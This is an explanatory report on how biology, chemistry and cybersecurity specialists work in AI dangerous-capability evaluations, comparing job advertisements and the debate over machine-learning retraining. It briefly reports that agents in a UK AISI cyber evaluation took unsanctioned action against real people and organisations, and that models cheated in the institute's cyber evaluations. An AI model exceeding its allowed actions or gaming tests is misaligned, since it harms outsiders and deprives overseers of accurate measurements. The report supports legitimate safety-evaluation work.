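# Biosecurity, Cybersecurity and Chemistry Experts in AI Capability Evaluation: The Career Route and the Debate over Machine-Learning Skills

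## What a dangerous-capability evaluation involves and who carries it out

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm, such as making a biological or chemical weapon or carrying out a serious cyberattack. Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general AI models (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), run these tests on their own models. Government bodies run them too. The first such institute was the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025.

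The question is whether a virologist, a chemist or a security specialist can do this work without becoming a machine-learning researcher. Here, "domain experts" means people trained in biology, chemistry, biosecurity, weapons defence or cybersecurity. "Machine-learning retraining" means enough study or practice to qualify for research or engineering jobs in machine learning, which is far more than learning to use a model well and discuss its faults. An evaluation has roughly eight steps that require different knowledge, so any answer has to start with them.

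### The British starting point

The British government had few AI researchers when it began this work. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), which became UK AISI, published its first progress report in September 2023. When its chair, Ian Hogarth, arrived in June, he found one frontier AI researcher in a department of roughly 1,500 civil servants. Eleven weeks later, the Taskforce had a team with over 50 years of combined experience at the frontier of AI, and Hogarth was asking more AI researchers to apply.

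Much of the knowledge of attacks and weapons came from outside the team. An advisory board included the director of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, as well as the deputy national security adviser and the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. The board's only medical member, a general practitioner, was there to speak about AI in everyday care. The team also partnered with Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity firm, and a group at RAND, a non-profit research organisation.

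The British state already employed people who understood attackers, but it had almost nobody who could work on a frontier model. It hired to fill that gap, which does not show that either skill matters more. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the institute had roughly 100 employees by May 2026, from intelligence agencies, academia and technology companies.

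### From threat model to expert baseline

The UK AI Security Institute's (UK AISI's) main early account of its methods is *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024. That account is now dated. By the time of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025, the institute had studied more than 30 systems and was testing models on mock computer networks. But most of the kinds of test are the same in both documents, and the order of work described below fits both.

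An evaluation begins with a threat model, which describes who might cause harm, by what steps, and which step an AI model could make easier. Evaluators can't interpret a score without one, because different actors need different help. A lone novice with no laboratory experience would want different help from a well-funded group that lacks only time, and a test that simulates one may be useless for the other. Building a threat model often requires highly sensitive information about routes to harm and actual threat actors. This is work for weapons specialists, security professionals and intelligence analysts, with some advice from people who know what models can plausibly do. UK AISI also wants to derive thresholds from its threat models, so that evaluators decide before the test which results would be alarming.

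Evaluators then choose the tasks. The cheapest kind is a set of several hundred short questions. Long-form tasks require a model to write a complete laboratory plan. In a "capture the flag" challenge, a model with software tools searches for a piece of text hidden on a target computer. In red teaming, a specialist tests the model in an open-ended session by acting as an adversary would. The most expensive kind is the uplift study, an experiment that compares how well people do a task with and without the model's help.

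Testing for the harm itself would be dangerous, so evaluators substitute safer tasks and then need domain experts to confirm that these draw on the same abilities. *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen's account of UK AISI's practice in 2024, reports that question writers often slip into writing "exam-like" questions when the aim is to ask what a real user would ask. It also calls for questions that a quick internet search will not settle. Many of the best candidates concern tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions do not fully convey, and somebody who has never done the procedure is unlikely to think of them. Domain and engineering knowledge overlap more in cybersecurity, since whoever builds a vulnerable network for a model to attack has to be both a security specialist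 and a competent programmer.

Each task then needs an answer key or, for open-ended answers, a scoring rubric that lists what a response must contain for full or partial marks. Domain experts write the rubrics. A second language model, the autograder, applies them, because having specialists grade every answer would be too slow and expensive. Specialists still check the autograder. According to Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, UK AISI typically has experts, usually with PhDs in the relevant discipline, grade 50 answers from each new system on each question set, and compares their marks with the autograder's.

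A harmless test shows why it matters that experts check an autograder's work. *Long-Form Tasks*, by Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink, describes asking models to plan the genetic engineering of a petunia. The autograder judged 86% of the best model's plans feasible. When human experts regraded a small sample of the plans it had passed, they marked down more than 70% of them. The experts used the same rubric but applied it more strictly, mainly on whether a plan had to name one particular component. Judging whether the omission would make the experiment fail takes someone who knows the procedure. Getting the autograder to apply that judgment involves rewriting prompts and measuring agreement, which is closer to machine-learning work. The paper adds that its scoring rules rested on the opinions of a small set of experts, so one specialist's habits can affect the scores.

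To interpret a model's score, evaluators need an expert baseline, the score that human specialists reach on the same test. On the question sets in the UK AI Security Institute's 2025 report, PhD holders or equivalent professionals scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. A model that scored 50% would therefore have beaten them, although 50% looks like a poor exam result. Domain experts mostly just take the test at this stage, which is useful but not much of a career. Designing the baseline takes the skills of an experimental scientist, who must decide how much time to allow, whether to permit web searches and how to pay participants. The institute tried a flat fee per answer with a bonus for correct ones, and found that some participants gave short, wrong answers to hard questions and moved on.

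### From elicitation to advice on release

Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability in a test, through prompts, tools, software or further training. It requires more machine-learning and engineering skill than any other step. An evaluator may give the model a command line, have it produce several answers and pick the best, or wrap it in a program that lets it plan and retry. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from July 2025, cites research that found gains equivalent to increasing a model's training compute five- to twentyfold. In one case, the institute spent two weeks improving the software around a model and raised its score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points.

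Newcomers can easily overstate a model's ability by tuning prompts on the same questions that later produce the score, so evaluators use separate questions for tuning and scoring. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests may also refuse test questions, so UK AISI asks developers for a version without that training. Domain knowledge helps because a user who knows the subject can write better prompts and tell a good answer from a bad one, but it does not replace engineering skill.

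Running the test is largely software work. Evaluators repeat each task several times, since a model's answers vary, and decide how much computation to allow, which can change the result severalfold. The AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability*, from mid-2026, estimates that with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the units of text a model processes), the best models can complete, with 80% reliability, cyber tasks that would take a skilled person about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, the estimate rises to about 14 hours. The test environment also needs secure engineering. In 2026 the Institute disclosed that agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

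Timing affects who does what. UK AISI prepares its tests before a new model arrives. In 2024 it was aiming for a tiered system in which automated tests would come first, with a report within two weeks, and full expert red teaming or an uplift study would follow only if the early results looked worrying. Under such a system, domain experts make much of their contribution to a quick test through the rubrics, before testing begins.

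Interpreting the score takes both engineering and subject knowledge. A low score might mean that the model lacks the ability, or that a tool broke. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports refusals and faulty tool use among 6,390 test transcripts reviewed by UK AISI researchers. A high score can also mislead; in July 2026 the institute reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Catching these problems takes someone who can read an agent's log. But even when the log shows no such problems, an engineer still cannot tell whether a correct written plan would get a novice through the actual experiment. Pencharz and colleagues concede that their method leaves this question open, because text-based tasks omit the trial and error of a real laboratory.

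In the last step, evaluators advise those who decide on release whether a lab should ship the model, delay it, or add protections first. This advice draws on the threat model and on a policy judgement about how much risk is acceptable. Ilott and Leung, writing in *Our First Year* as UK AISI's director and chief technology officer, said that the institute's tests are not safety certificates and that it never endorses a model as safe. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to bring in "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" besides their own staff, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*.

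### An invented example

In a hypothetical evaluation, a team writes 100 questions about why routine laboratory procedures fail, such as why a dye smeared across a gel or why a culture of baker's yeast stopped growing. With good elicitation and a correct answer key, a model gets 60 right, and human specialists get 50.

Now suppose that nobody on the team has worked in a laboratory, and that 20 of the answer keys are wrong. The score can move by up to 20 points in either direction. It falls to 40 if the model answered all 20 of those questions correctly and every answer is marked wrong, and it rises to 80 if the model got all 20 wrong and its answers match the faulty keys. A less extreme result is more likely. For example, if the model gets 12 of the 20 right and none of its other eight answers match the faulty keys, the score is 48.

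The baseline offsets some of this error because the specialists sat the same test. If they answered 10 of the 20 correctly, they lose 10 marks and drop to 40, and the model is still ahead. The baseline doesn't help when the faulty key repeats a textbook error that the model has learned and that specialists have unlearned through lab work. The model then earns marks for answers that a practitioner would reject.

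Suppose instead that the answer keys are correct but nobody on the team knows how to elicit the model's full ability. The model refuses some questions, runs out of room on others, and scores 35. Comparing this with the specialists' 50 does not correct the error, because weak elicitation lowers only the model's score. The team reports that the model is well below the specialists' level when its true score is above theirs. The two faults can also partly cancel out. If faulty keys add 20 undeserved marks to the model's 35 correct answers, it scores 55, which is close to the true 60 despite both faults.

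Missing either kind of expertise can spoil the result, so a team needs both. This does not mean that any one person must have both, and much of the disagreement over retraining is about how cleanly a team can divide the work.

### Three kinds of job

News reports on hiring tend to conflate three kinds of job. Capability evaluators measure what a model can do. Safeguards staff work on measures that stop or detect misuse, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests or monitoring conversations for dangerous content. Some build these measures, and others try to break them. Policy and enforcement staff write the rules for users and act against accounts that violate them.

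A virologist could work as an evaluator, a safeguards specialist or an enforcement analyst, but the daily work would differ. When a model answers a question about a pathogen, an evaluator judges whether the answer is correct and would help someone cause harm. A safeguards specialist checks whether a filter would have caught it without also blocking vaccine researchers. An enforcement analyst looks at the customer and considers whether to close the account.

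Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) counted 32 openings at Anthropic for people to prevent misuse, and described enforcement analysts, pre-release stress-testing of models and a research post at OpenAI as parts of one hiring drive. Even enforcement work can involve coding, as Anthropic's job ad *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Cyber Harm* (2026) requires proficiency in SQL or Python. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s job ads read like a threat assessment*, which drew on the Axios story, therefore oversimplified when it told readers that "The work is not coding."

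Job titles are not much better as a guide. At Anthropic, the *Policy Manager, Chemical Weapons and High Yield Explosives* sounds like a rule-writing post, but its duties include designing capability evaluations and building threat models. The *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Safety Evaluations* combines all three kinds of work in its title. The *Research Engineer/Scientist, CBRN (Rad/Nuke)* belongs to a safeguards team (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, the usual label for weapons of mass harm). A count of "AI weapons experts" hired therefore gives very little indication of how many of them evaluate capabilities, and only the duties listed in an advertisement show which job it is for.

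## The case that domain experts can contribute without retraining

The case for hiring virologists and chemists without retraining them is that their expertise is scarce. Software engineers work in every industry, so an evaluation team can recruit them in the ordinary way. Very few people have spent years working with dangerous viruses or on defence against chemical weapons, and training another takes a doctorate and several years of practice. If the team can divide the work between engineers and domain experts, having an expert study machine learning wastes time they could spend using their scarcer skills.

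### Why subject judgement is hard to replace

An evaluation team has to decide what to test, and precise measurement won't help if it picks the wrong task. In chemistry, for example, the essay *Mind the Chemical Gap* argues that evaluators have used biology as a proxy. OpenAI treats biological and chemical capability as one category and uses biological tests as the indicator for its high-risk thresholds. In May 2025, RAND tested 27 frontier models on eight benchmarks of biological knowledge. The essay grants that there was a good reason to focus on biology, since a biological weapon can replicate and spread, which makes the worst case worse. But biological tests can indicate chemical capability only if the two change together. *It's time we took chem out of chem bio* raises a similar concern that problems specific to chemistry will get lost in work on biology. A chemist would probably notice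 this gap quickly, while an engineer could run the biology tests flawlessly for years without seeing it.

Evaluations also need someone who can judge whether an answer would work. Language models write fluently and confidently even when the procedure they describe is unsound, and a reader from outside the field can assess only the fluency. In the petunia test, the automated grader passed every plan that specialists rechecked, but the specialists marked down most of them. Mistakes in an answer key are also hard to notice, because they don't show up in the log as a broken tool does, and someone who doesn't know the subject can't tell a wrong key from a right one.

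Evaluators also have to judge what a score means for real risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, told the US standards agency NIST that a model's success at a specific task "can be easily overinterpreted". *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) recommends more precise threat models, and experiments with clear controls and realistic conditions, over tests that lack rigour. This advice is about policy rather than hiring, but controls and realism are everyday concerns for an experimental biologist and have little to do with how a neural network works.

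On this view, engineers supply everything except the domain expertise, as they already do at some organisations. Heaton (2025), in *Come and work with me on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team*, describes engineers building evaluations with "internal domain leads and external domain experts". External experts can do some of this work without changing jobs. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, has recruited specialists to write and review practical laboratory questions, so that it could compare experts, non-experts and models on the same tasks.

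The argument has two weak points. First, faulty elicitation can be as hard to notice as a faulty answer key, and knowing virology does little to help an expert spot it. Second, specialists can mark a model's answers only while they know more than the model does. Where models have overtaken them on written questions, their advantage is limited to what they can check at the bench or to knowing which written questions were worth asking.

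### Who has argued for it

Few people have publicly made the full case that domain experts can contribute without retraining. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, came close in his 2023 list, *Jobs that can help with the most important century*. For research and engineering on AI safety, he asked for "Technical ability (but not necessarily AI background)", and he had seen people switch from fields such as physics and succeed very quickly. But he was writing mostly about alignment research, which tries to stop AI systems from pursuing aims of their own, and he did not single out biologists or chemists. He also pointed readers to on-the-job training and programmes for learning the necessary skills fast, so his list supports short retraining better than no retraining.

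Karnofsky returned to the subject in October 2025 in *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview by the careers-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours. In its summary, 80,000 Hours wrote that the field needs diverse skills, "not just ML researchers", and named legal, policy, security and operations skills. Karnofsky listed tracking what AI can do in biology among the useful jobs in pandemic preparedness, but didn't specify who should do it. By then he worked at Anthropic, one of the main recruiters, and he has a large financial stake in the company because his wife is its president and a co-founder.

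In *AI security*, 80,000 Hours tells experienced security staff that they can contribute without already knowing AI security.

Carol Kuntz of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, makes the most general case in *Help Wanted: AI Needs Domain Experts*. She writes about military algorithms rather than weapons-capability tests, but one of her examples is relevant to both. An algorithm that has learned to identify enemy tanks very accurately from data on Russian tanks becomes dangerous in an operation where a coalition partner drives Russian tanks. The mathematics is fine, and only somebody who knows the coalition can see the problem. Kuntz still wants soldiers to learn the assumptions behind the algorithms they use and to practise spotting where those assumptions fail. This is much less than retraining as a machine-learning researcher, and it is close to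 what employers now ask for.

### The virologist post at the UK institute

The clearest statement from an employer is in the AI Security Institute's job advertisement *Research Scientist (Virologist), Chem-Bio*, which had a deadline of 6 September 2026. The institute tells applicants, "You do not need to be a machine learning researcher", but they must know enough about frontier AI and its uses in biology to discuss test design with researchers and judge what counts as good evidence. The successful candidate joins a team that already has machine-learning researchers, software engineers, virologists, bacteriologists, behavioural scientists and policy specialists.

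This is clearly a capability-evaluation job, and its duties cover most of an evaluation. The virologist designs, develops and runs tests of what general and specialised models can do in virology. They also help the institute turn vague questions about biological risk into claims that an experiment can settle, which includes choosing the scoring rubrics and the process for expert review. After the test, the virologist interprets the findings, with attention to false positives and false negatives, and briefs senior officials. They also advise on safeguards.

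Applicants need a PhD in virology, microbiology or a related field, or equivalent practical experience, and must know how to design and criticise experiments whose answer is unknown in advance. The requirement most likely to stop a laboratory virologist is experience of applying biosecurity principles to emerging technologies, "ideally including AI systems". Someone who has spent fifteen years on influenza but never assessed how others might misuse the work would struggle to meet this requirement, and a course in machine learning would not help.

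The institute lists coding and command-line skills only as things that strong candidates may have. It lists hands-on laboratory or clinical virology the same way, which is more surprising. If tacit knowledge is what engineers most lack, one would expect the institute to require that experience. Perhaps it assumes that anybody with the required depth has done the bench work, or perhaps it can get that knowledge from other people on the team.

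The selection process has six steps:

1. A CV and short application questions.
2. A screening interview about skills, motivation and fit.
3. A take-home test of subject expertise and judgement.
4. A technical interview, in which the candidate discusses the test with one of the institute's own specialists.
5. A behavioural interview on communication, judgement and teamwork.
6. Half an hour with senior leadership.

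None of the descriptions mentions a coding exercise or a machine-learning exam. The fluency requirement presumably comes up in the technical interview, but the institute tests candidates on their own subject.

The institute does cite a need for "in depth technical expertise in frontier AI safety" to explain why the post sits outside a standard civil-service pay framework, which suggests that domain expertise alone is not enough. But the same sentence appears in the AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest* form for the chemistry and biology team, so it is probably stock text, and the detailed requirements are a better guide.

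### What the companies ask for

Google DeepMind comes closest to the institute's approach. Its *Chemist*, hired on a 12-month contract, would devise evaluations, help to build and run them, and brief the executives who decide on release. The company prefers familiarity with machine learning but requires a doctorate in synthetic organic chemistry, at least two years of postdoctoral or equivalent experience, first-author publications, and a thorough knowledge of the Chemical Weapons Convention and related agreements. It also expects the chemist to translate chemical risks into technical requirements for AI safety, which would be hard for somebody who knew nothing about models.

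Google DeepMind's *Principal Virologist*, published in July 2026, is a much more senior role of the same kind. The virologist personally carries out advanced biology evaluations, shapes the company's safeguards and reports to its leaders. Experience with language models and comfort with basic coding are again preferred but not required. Unlike the British institute, the company requires laboratory work under high containment. It has also advertised a *Senior Virologist* role on the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board, with duties that include designing and running biology safety evaluations.

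The jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic are more mixed. OpenAI's *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist* shapes test questions and success criteria and runs the company's "bio bounty" programmes, which reward outside researchers for eligible findings. The post belongs to a team that identifies and reduces abuse. Anthropic's manager for chemical weapons and explosives designs capability evaluations, but also reviews user traffic for violations, responds to urgent cases and helps software engineers build detection tools.

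| Post | Kind of work | Subject experience | AI or machine learning | Place | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, Virologist | Capability evaluation | PhD or equivalent practical experience | Fluency required, coding optional | London | £65,000–£145,000 |
| Google DeepMind, Chemist | Capability evaluation | PhD and 2 years' further experience | Preferred | Mountain View, 12 months | $166,000–$244,000 |
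| Google DeepMind, Principal Virologist | Capability evaluation and safeguards strategy | PhD or equivalent, and 15 years with dangerous pathogens | Preferred | Six US locations | $307,000–$427,000 |
| OpenAI, Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist | Mainly safeguards, some evaluation design | At least 8 years in CBRN | Evaluation experience preferred, some technical fluency expected | San Francisco, Seattle or remote in the US | $158,400–$320,000 |
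| Anthropic, Policy Manager | Policy and enforcement, some evaluation design | PhD and at least 5 years in weapons or explosives defence | None listed | San Francisco or Washington | $245,000–$285,000 |

Employers will take domain experts without machine-learning retraining for all five posts, but that isn't true of every job with "biological" in the title. OpenAI, for instance, asks for machine-learning research engineering in its *Researcher, Frontier Biological and Chemical Risks* post.

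That researcher post appears to be the one for which Axios reported a base salary of $295,000 to $445,000 in July 2026, well above the range for OpenAI's biosafety specialist. The gap might suggest that subject judgement is not the scarcer skill, but the principal virologist's pay is nearly as high, and the highest range is for a job that looks like safeguards work. Anthropic offers $375,000 to $455,000 for that job, listed as *Threat Intelligence Manager* on the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board. These posts differ too much in seniority and type of work for pay to show which skill is scarcer.

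### The objection to handling weapons information

In March 2026, the BBC reported on Anthropic's chemical weapons post and a similar one at OpenAI. Semafor's *Anthropic hires explosives expert to prevent misuse* (2026) summarised the story and gave the usual reason for such jobs, which is that AI has made coding and translation easier for amateurs and could also make it easier for them to build explosives or "dirty" radiological bombs. The headline was slightly premature, since a copy of Anthropic's advertisement is dated 28 April.

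Stephanie Hare, a technology researcher, and others objected that it is risky for AI systems to handle weapons information at all. On this view, hiring a weapons chemist to work on a model does not make the model safer and may expose it to dangerous knowledge.

In July, an Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that keeping models from providing harmful information was "central to responsible development", so the company hires people who understand particular harms to stress-test its systems and strengthen its defences before release. The spokesperson said the job titles name the exact harm because the company could not otherwise recruit the right candidates. Axios put the pay for the company's 32 openings in the mid to upper $200,000s.

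This is a fairly convincing defence of testing. A model learns chemistry from its training data whether or not the company employs a chemist, and declining to test it would leave the ability in place and unmeasured. Harmless substitute tasks reduce the risk further. The reply is weaker on the documents that the work produces. Private companies now hold detailed threat models and rubrics for questions about real weapons, which would be dangerous if they leaked. Hare's objection is a reason for tight security and for writing down as little as possible, but hardly for giving the work to engineers, who are less likely to recognise which details are dangerous.

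### Vetting, place and seniority

The British government deals with the same problem by vetting its staff, which excludes some people who would otherwise suit the job. The AI Security Institute's virologist must pass a Security Check, for which candidates should normally have lived in the UK for the past five years. The virologist must also undergo a further clearance, Developed Vetting. The September 2026 job advertisement gives the typical residence for Developed Vetting as "around 10 years", but the institute's undated expression-of-interest page gives a lower requirement of five of the last ten years, including one unbroken period of 12 months.

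The two may be compatible, if ten years is typical and five is the minimum. But a virologist who moved to Britain seven years ago would qualify under one page and look doubtful under the other. Both pages refer candidates to the GOV.UK guidance on clearance levels, and somebody in that position should ask the institute before spending a weekend on the take-home test. Nationality may be less of an obstacle than residence, since the institute says it may be able to offer roles to people of any nationality. It sponsors the clearance, so applicants don't need to hold one already. They must live in the UK, work at least nine days a fortnight and spend three days a week in the London office.

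Domain experts cannot currently take the government route in the United States. CAISI, the institute's American counterpart within NIST, has a chemistry and biology team that develops, runs and interprets evaluations. Its careers page, last updated on 30 September 2026, listed that team and the other five as "not hiring at this time". CAISI requires its hires to be US citizens.

This leaves American applicants with the companies, whose jobs cluster around San Francisco and a few other cities. Anthropic sponsors visas for some roles. Outside the US, the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board lists a Threat Modeler Lead post at Google DeepMind in London, which helps shape evaluations and deployment decisions.

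Seniority requirements exclude more people than any of this. Among the company posts in the table, the least demanding requires a doctorate plus two years of experience, and it lasts 12 months. A new PhD has a better chance at the British institute, where the pay scale starts at £65,000. The institute invites expressions of interest at all levels of seniority, though these are only requests to hear about future vacancies. It also describes the virologist as a "senior technical expert".

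Experienced people can struggle to enter the field too. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 professionals trying to enter the wider field and seven people on the hiring side. One organisation had 670 applications for a single post, and one candidate went through eight stages in eight months. Most of the professionals came forward after an earlier article by the same writers, so the sample may lean towards people with complaints, and few of the jobs they sought resemble a virologist's. A reader with more than 20 years in public health added that several people had called former government employees a poor fit for AI because they were "too rigid and rule-bound". That judgement looks wrong for capability evaluation. Google DeepMind will accept classified reports from its chemist in place of published papers, and it wants its principal virologist to have spent 15 years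 in national security, defence or biosecurity.

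## The case that machine-learning and engineering skills matter more

The opposing view is that a good evaluation depends mainly on the people who build and run it. Poor elicitation can only lower a model's score, so a team without strong engineers will tend to conclude that a dangerous model is harmless, which is the error evaluators most want to avoid.

That error is also harder to correct than a faulty answer key, which an outside specialist can check in an afternoon. When someone doubts the elicitation, an engineer has to improve the software around the model and rerun the test, and even if the score rises, further improvements might raise it again.

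*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI capabilities, argues that a claim about what a model can do applies only to one test set-up unless it comes with a description of the elicitation. It cites Apollo Research, which evaluates models, as observing that models that fail without tools often succeed with better elicitation.

Even careful testers can struggle to interpret a poor result. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) measures how much models improve with more computation. The researchers ran every test with one simple scaffold, the program that lets a model reason, act and try again, and they treat their results as a lower bound. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, extra computation helped only a little. The models may have lacked the knowledge, the automated judge may have been unable to tell good answers apart, or the scaffold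 may have suited the task badly. A doctor could help investigate the first two explanations, but an engineer is needed to rule out the third.

### Whom to employ and whom to pay by the hour

Hardly anybody disputes that a team needs engineers. The argument that they matter more is that a test needs subject knowledge mostly at the start, but needs engineering for as long as it is used. Suppose a team wants 300 biology questions, and a specialist takes two hours to write and check each one. That is 600 hours, or about 16 weeks of one person's time. Engineers then have to run the questions on every new model, repair whatever breaks, and rework the elicitation as techniques improve. On this view, the team should employ the engineers and hire virologists as consultants paid by the hour.

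Employers do organise some of the work this way. OpenAI's biosafety specialist manages a pool of outside researchers, and Google DeepMind wanted its chemist for only 12 months. Meanwhile, the chemistry and biology team at Britain's AI Security Institute is building a dedicated engineering group. Its *Engineering Lead*, a £125,000 post, would run the group and build the platforms researchers use for experiments. Computational biology is one of several optional extras for that post. The team's *Senior Software Engineer, Chem-Bio* needs experience with cloud computing and with scheduling large numbers of computing jobs, but doesn't need a background in biology either.

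These are mostly software-engineering skills. The senior engineer should know the common machine-learning tools, but the institute says they need not be a researcher. A virologist hoping to compete for such a job would gain more from studying software engineering than machine learning.

The software has also grown substantial enough that other organisations use it. The AI Security Institute released Inspect, its toolkit for running evaluations, in May 2024, and Inspect powers many of the institute's tests, according to its *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* (June 2026). It has also helped CAISI, Apollo Research and the evaluator METR adopt its tools for sandboxing, or confining a model to a sealed-off environment while it works. This partly weakens the argument that engineering skills matter more, since a small team that can download the toolkit has less to build itself.

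Hourly consulting works best for writing questions and rubrics about harmless substitute tasks. It works much less well for threat models, which draw on sensitive information that a government will not share with a consultant who lacks clearance. Somebody also has to choose the consultants and notice their mistakes, and a team of only engineers would have to judge virologists by how confident they sounded.

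### Two posts on one British team

Britain's AI Security Institute advertised a second research post alongside its virologist post, in the same team and with the same deadline of 6 September 2026. The *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio* must have worked directly with biological AI models, such as those that predict protein structures or design new proteins. Applicants also need a strong machine-learning background, practical experience of training, adapting or evaluating models, and the ability to write "robust, readable and maintainable Python code".

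The institute treats coding as a bonus for the virologist and deep expertise in a life science, including virology, as a bonus for the biological-models researcher. But the researcher still needs to know enough molecular biology, genomics or a related subject to judge whether an evaluation makes scientific sense. The institute therefore asks each to understand the other's field, and arguably asks more of the machine-learning researcher.

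Anyone can question a chatbot in English, but a specialised biological model may take a protein sequence and return a set of coordinates. An evaluator therefore has to write code even to use it, and may have to retrain it to see what it can do. The evaluator must also find out whether good results on a computer carry over to a laboratory, with help from published experiments, expert reviewers and outside laboratories.

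CAISI, the American institute, has set a stricter requirement. It was not hiring in September 2026, but it has advertised a similar post for evaluating biological models. Applicants needed at least a year of specialised experience that included research on machine-learning methods for biology. Education did not count towards this requirement, so a doctorate in virology would not have qualified anyone. The government classed the job as information technology.

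Both posts support the case for machine-learning skill, but only for tests of specialised biological models. They contain little about who should test a general chatbot's knowledge of virology.

### A weapons-expert job that asked for engineers

Journalists have reported an engineering job at OpenAI as though it were a job for weapons experts. The BBC's story about Anthropic's chemical weapons role, which MyJoyOnline reprinted, called the OpenAI job "a similar position". Semafor and The Jerusalem Post also grouped it with the hiring of weapons specialists. In July, The Next Web wrote that OpenAI "is doing the same" as Anthropic.

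OpenAI says it wants "exceptional research engineers" for the job of *Researcher, Frontier Biological and Chemical Risks*, according to a copy of the advertisement on the job board of Glynn Capital, an investment firm. It looks for experience in machine-learning engineering, monitoring models, building applications on language models, "and/or another technical domain applicable to AI risk". The advertisement does not mention a degree in biology or chemistry, or experience with weapons.

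A biologist could apply under "another technical domain", but the duties would be hard for somebody who cannot program. The researcher builds evaluations and the systems that run them, and maintains old evaluations so that they don't "silently regress". The researcher is also responsible for the evaluations' scientific validity, including the datasets, rubrics and guidance on thresholds, which elsewhere is largely the work of domain experts. OpenAI employs a biosafety specialist who helps shape test questions, but in this posting it puts an engineer in charge of the result.

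OpenAI has since closed the post, and the undated copy may differ from what the journalists saw. The reported top of the salary range fell from $455,000 in March to $445,000 in July, so the company may have changed the text as well. Even so, a chemist who applied because of the news reports would probably have been disappointed.

### Engineers who learn the subject at work

A team needs fewer biologists if its engineers can pick up enough biology on the job. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests the company's models for dangerous abilities, was partly set up on this principle in February 2025. According to Heaton, engineers built the sandboxes, the tools for analysing results, and the software "to squeeze the best possible performance from models", and they relied on domain leads and outside specialists for the subject matter. He called the engineering role the best job in the world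 for generalist engineers interested in AI.

Small research groups for biosecurity, cybersecurity and autonomy worked out how a model could cause catastrophic harm and what abilities it would need, but their members also designed evaluations and ran large experiments. Heaton's call as a whole was for "AI researchers and engineers", and the biosecurity posts were for a research engineer and a research scientist. So even the people closest to the subject matter were expected to do technical work, although the call is nearly two years old and the team may have changed.

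SecureBio goes further and hires engineers without requiring any background in biology. Jeff Kaufman (2025), in *Software Engineering at SecureBio*, announced two such jobs. In one of them, *Software Engineer, AI Safety and Biosecurity*, the engineer runs SecureBio's biosecurity tests on new models. Applicants need a year or two of professional programming, some statistics, and practice in using language models. The engineer reports to research scientists and flags odd results and possible scoring errors "for expert review", so others make the biological judgements.

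SecureBio's 2026 job posting for a *Senior Software Engineer, AI Benchmarking* requires at least five years of software experience and does not list biology, even as a preference. The job includes improving elicitation. As a biosecurity organisation, SecureBio presumably has enough biologists already, so its postings are a poor guide to what a team of engineers would lack.

Kaufman himself came from software. He leads SecureBio's project to detect new pathogens, although his last formal biology lessons were in ninth grade. He read about the field beforehand but learned nearly all the specific knowledge at work, as he had with online advertising. He thinks his skills suited the project because the group was too academic and had too little experience building things.

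Kaufman cautions that a large enough share of the team must have real training in the subject. An experienced engineer is then useful to specialists who are busy or lack engineering skills. His own project looks for pathogens rather than testing AI models, and he thinks it helped that people in the field already knew his writing. His story shows that an engineer can learn enough to build what biologists need, but not that he could replace them in judging whether an experiment would work.

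### Candidates with both skills

Some employers look for one person with both scientific expertise and engineering skills. Anthropic's April 2026 posting for a *Biological Safety Research Scientist* requires a doctorate in a life science or equivalent professional experience, and deep knowledge of how biologists measure and engineer living things. Applicants also need extensive experience of scientific computing and proficiency in programming. Experience with machine learning is preferred but not required.

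The scientist designs and runs capability evaluations, but most of the job concerns safeguards. This safeguards work includes preparing training data for the systems that detect misuse and studying real traffic to find what those systems miss. Machine-learning engineers train the systems. So Anthropic uses "both skills" to mean biology and programming, and it still divides the work between the scientist and the engineers.

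Someone with both scientific and engineering skills can find faults that two colleagues with one skill each might miss. If a model gives a strange answer about a cell culture, a biologist who programs can read the log, see that a tool cut off the end of the question, and recognise that the answer was sensible for the part the model received. An engineer might not notice that the answer was strange, and a biologist who could not read the log might blame the model.

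The drawback is that few people have both domain expertise and strong programming skills. A biologist who has spent years analysing genetic data in Python may qualify for Anthropic's post without retraining. One who has worked only at the bench would have to learn to program well, which takes serious work but much less than becoming a machine-learning researcher.

### Cybersecurity

The two sides have much less to argue about in cybersecurity, because most security specialists already program. They read code to find flaws and write small programs to test those flaws. AI capability evaluations are also software, so a security specialist can both design and build a cyber range, the mock network that a model attacks. A virologist who writes an excellent question about cell culture still needs somebody else to run the test.

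The AI Security Institute invites both security experts and software engineers, at every level of seniority, to express an interest in its Cyber and Autonomous Systems Team. It gives four examples of the daily work:

- building evaluations such as cyber ranges;
- testing models before their release, as the team did with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview;
- checking unexpected behaviour, such as models that cheat in tests;
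- answering urgent research questions, for instance about what open-weight models (those that anyone can download) can do.

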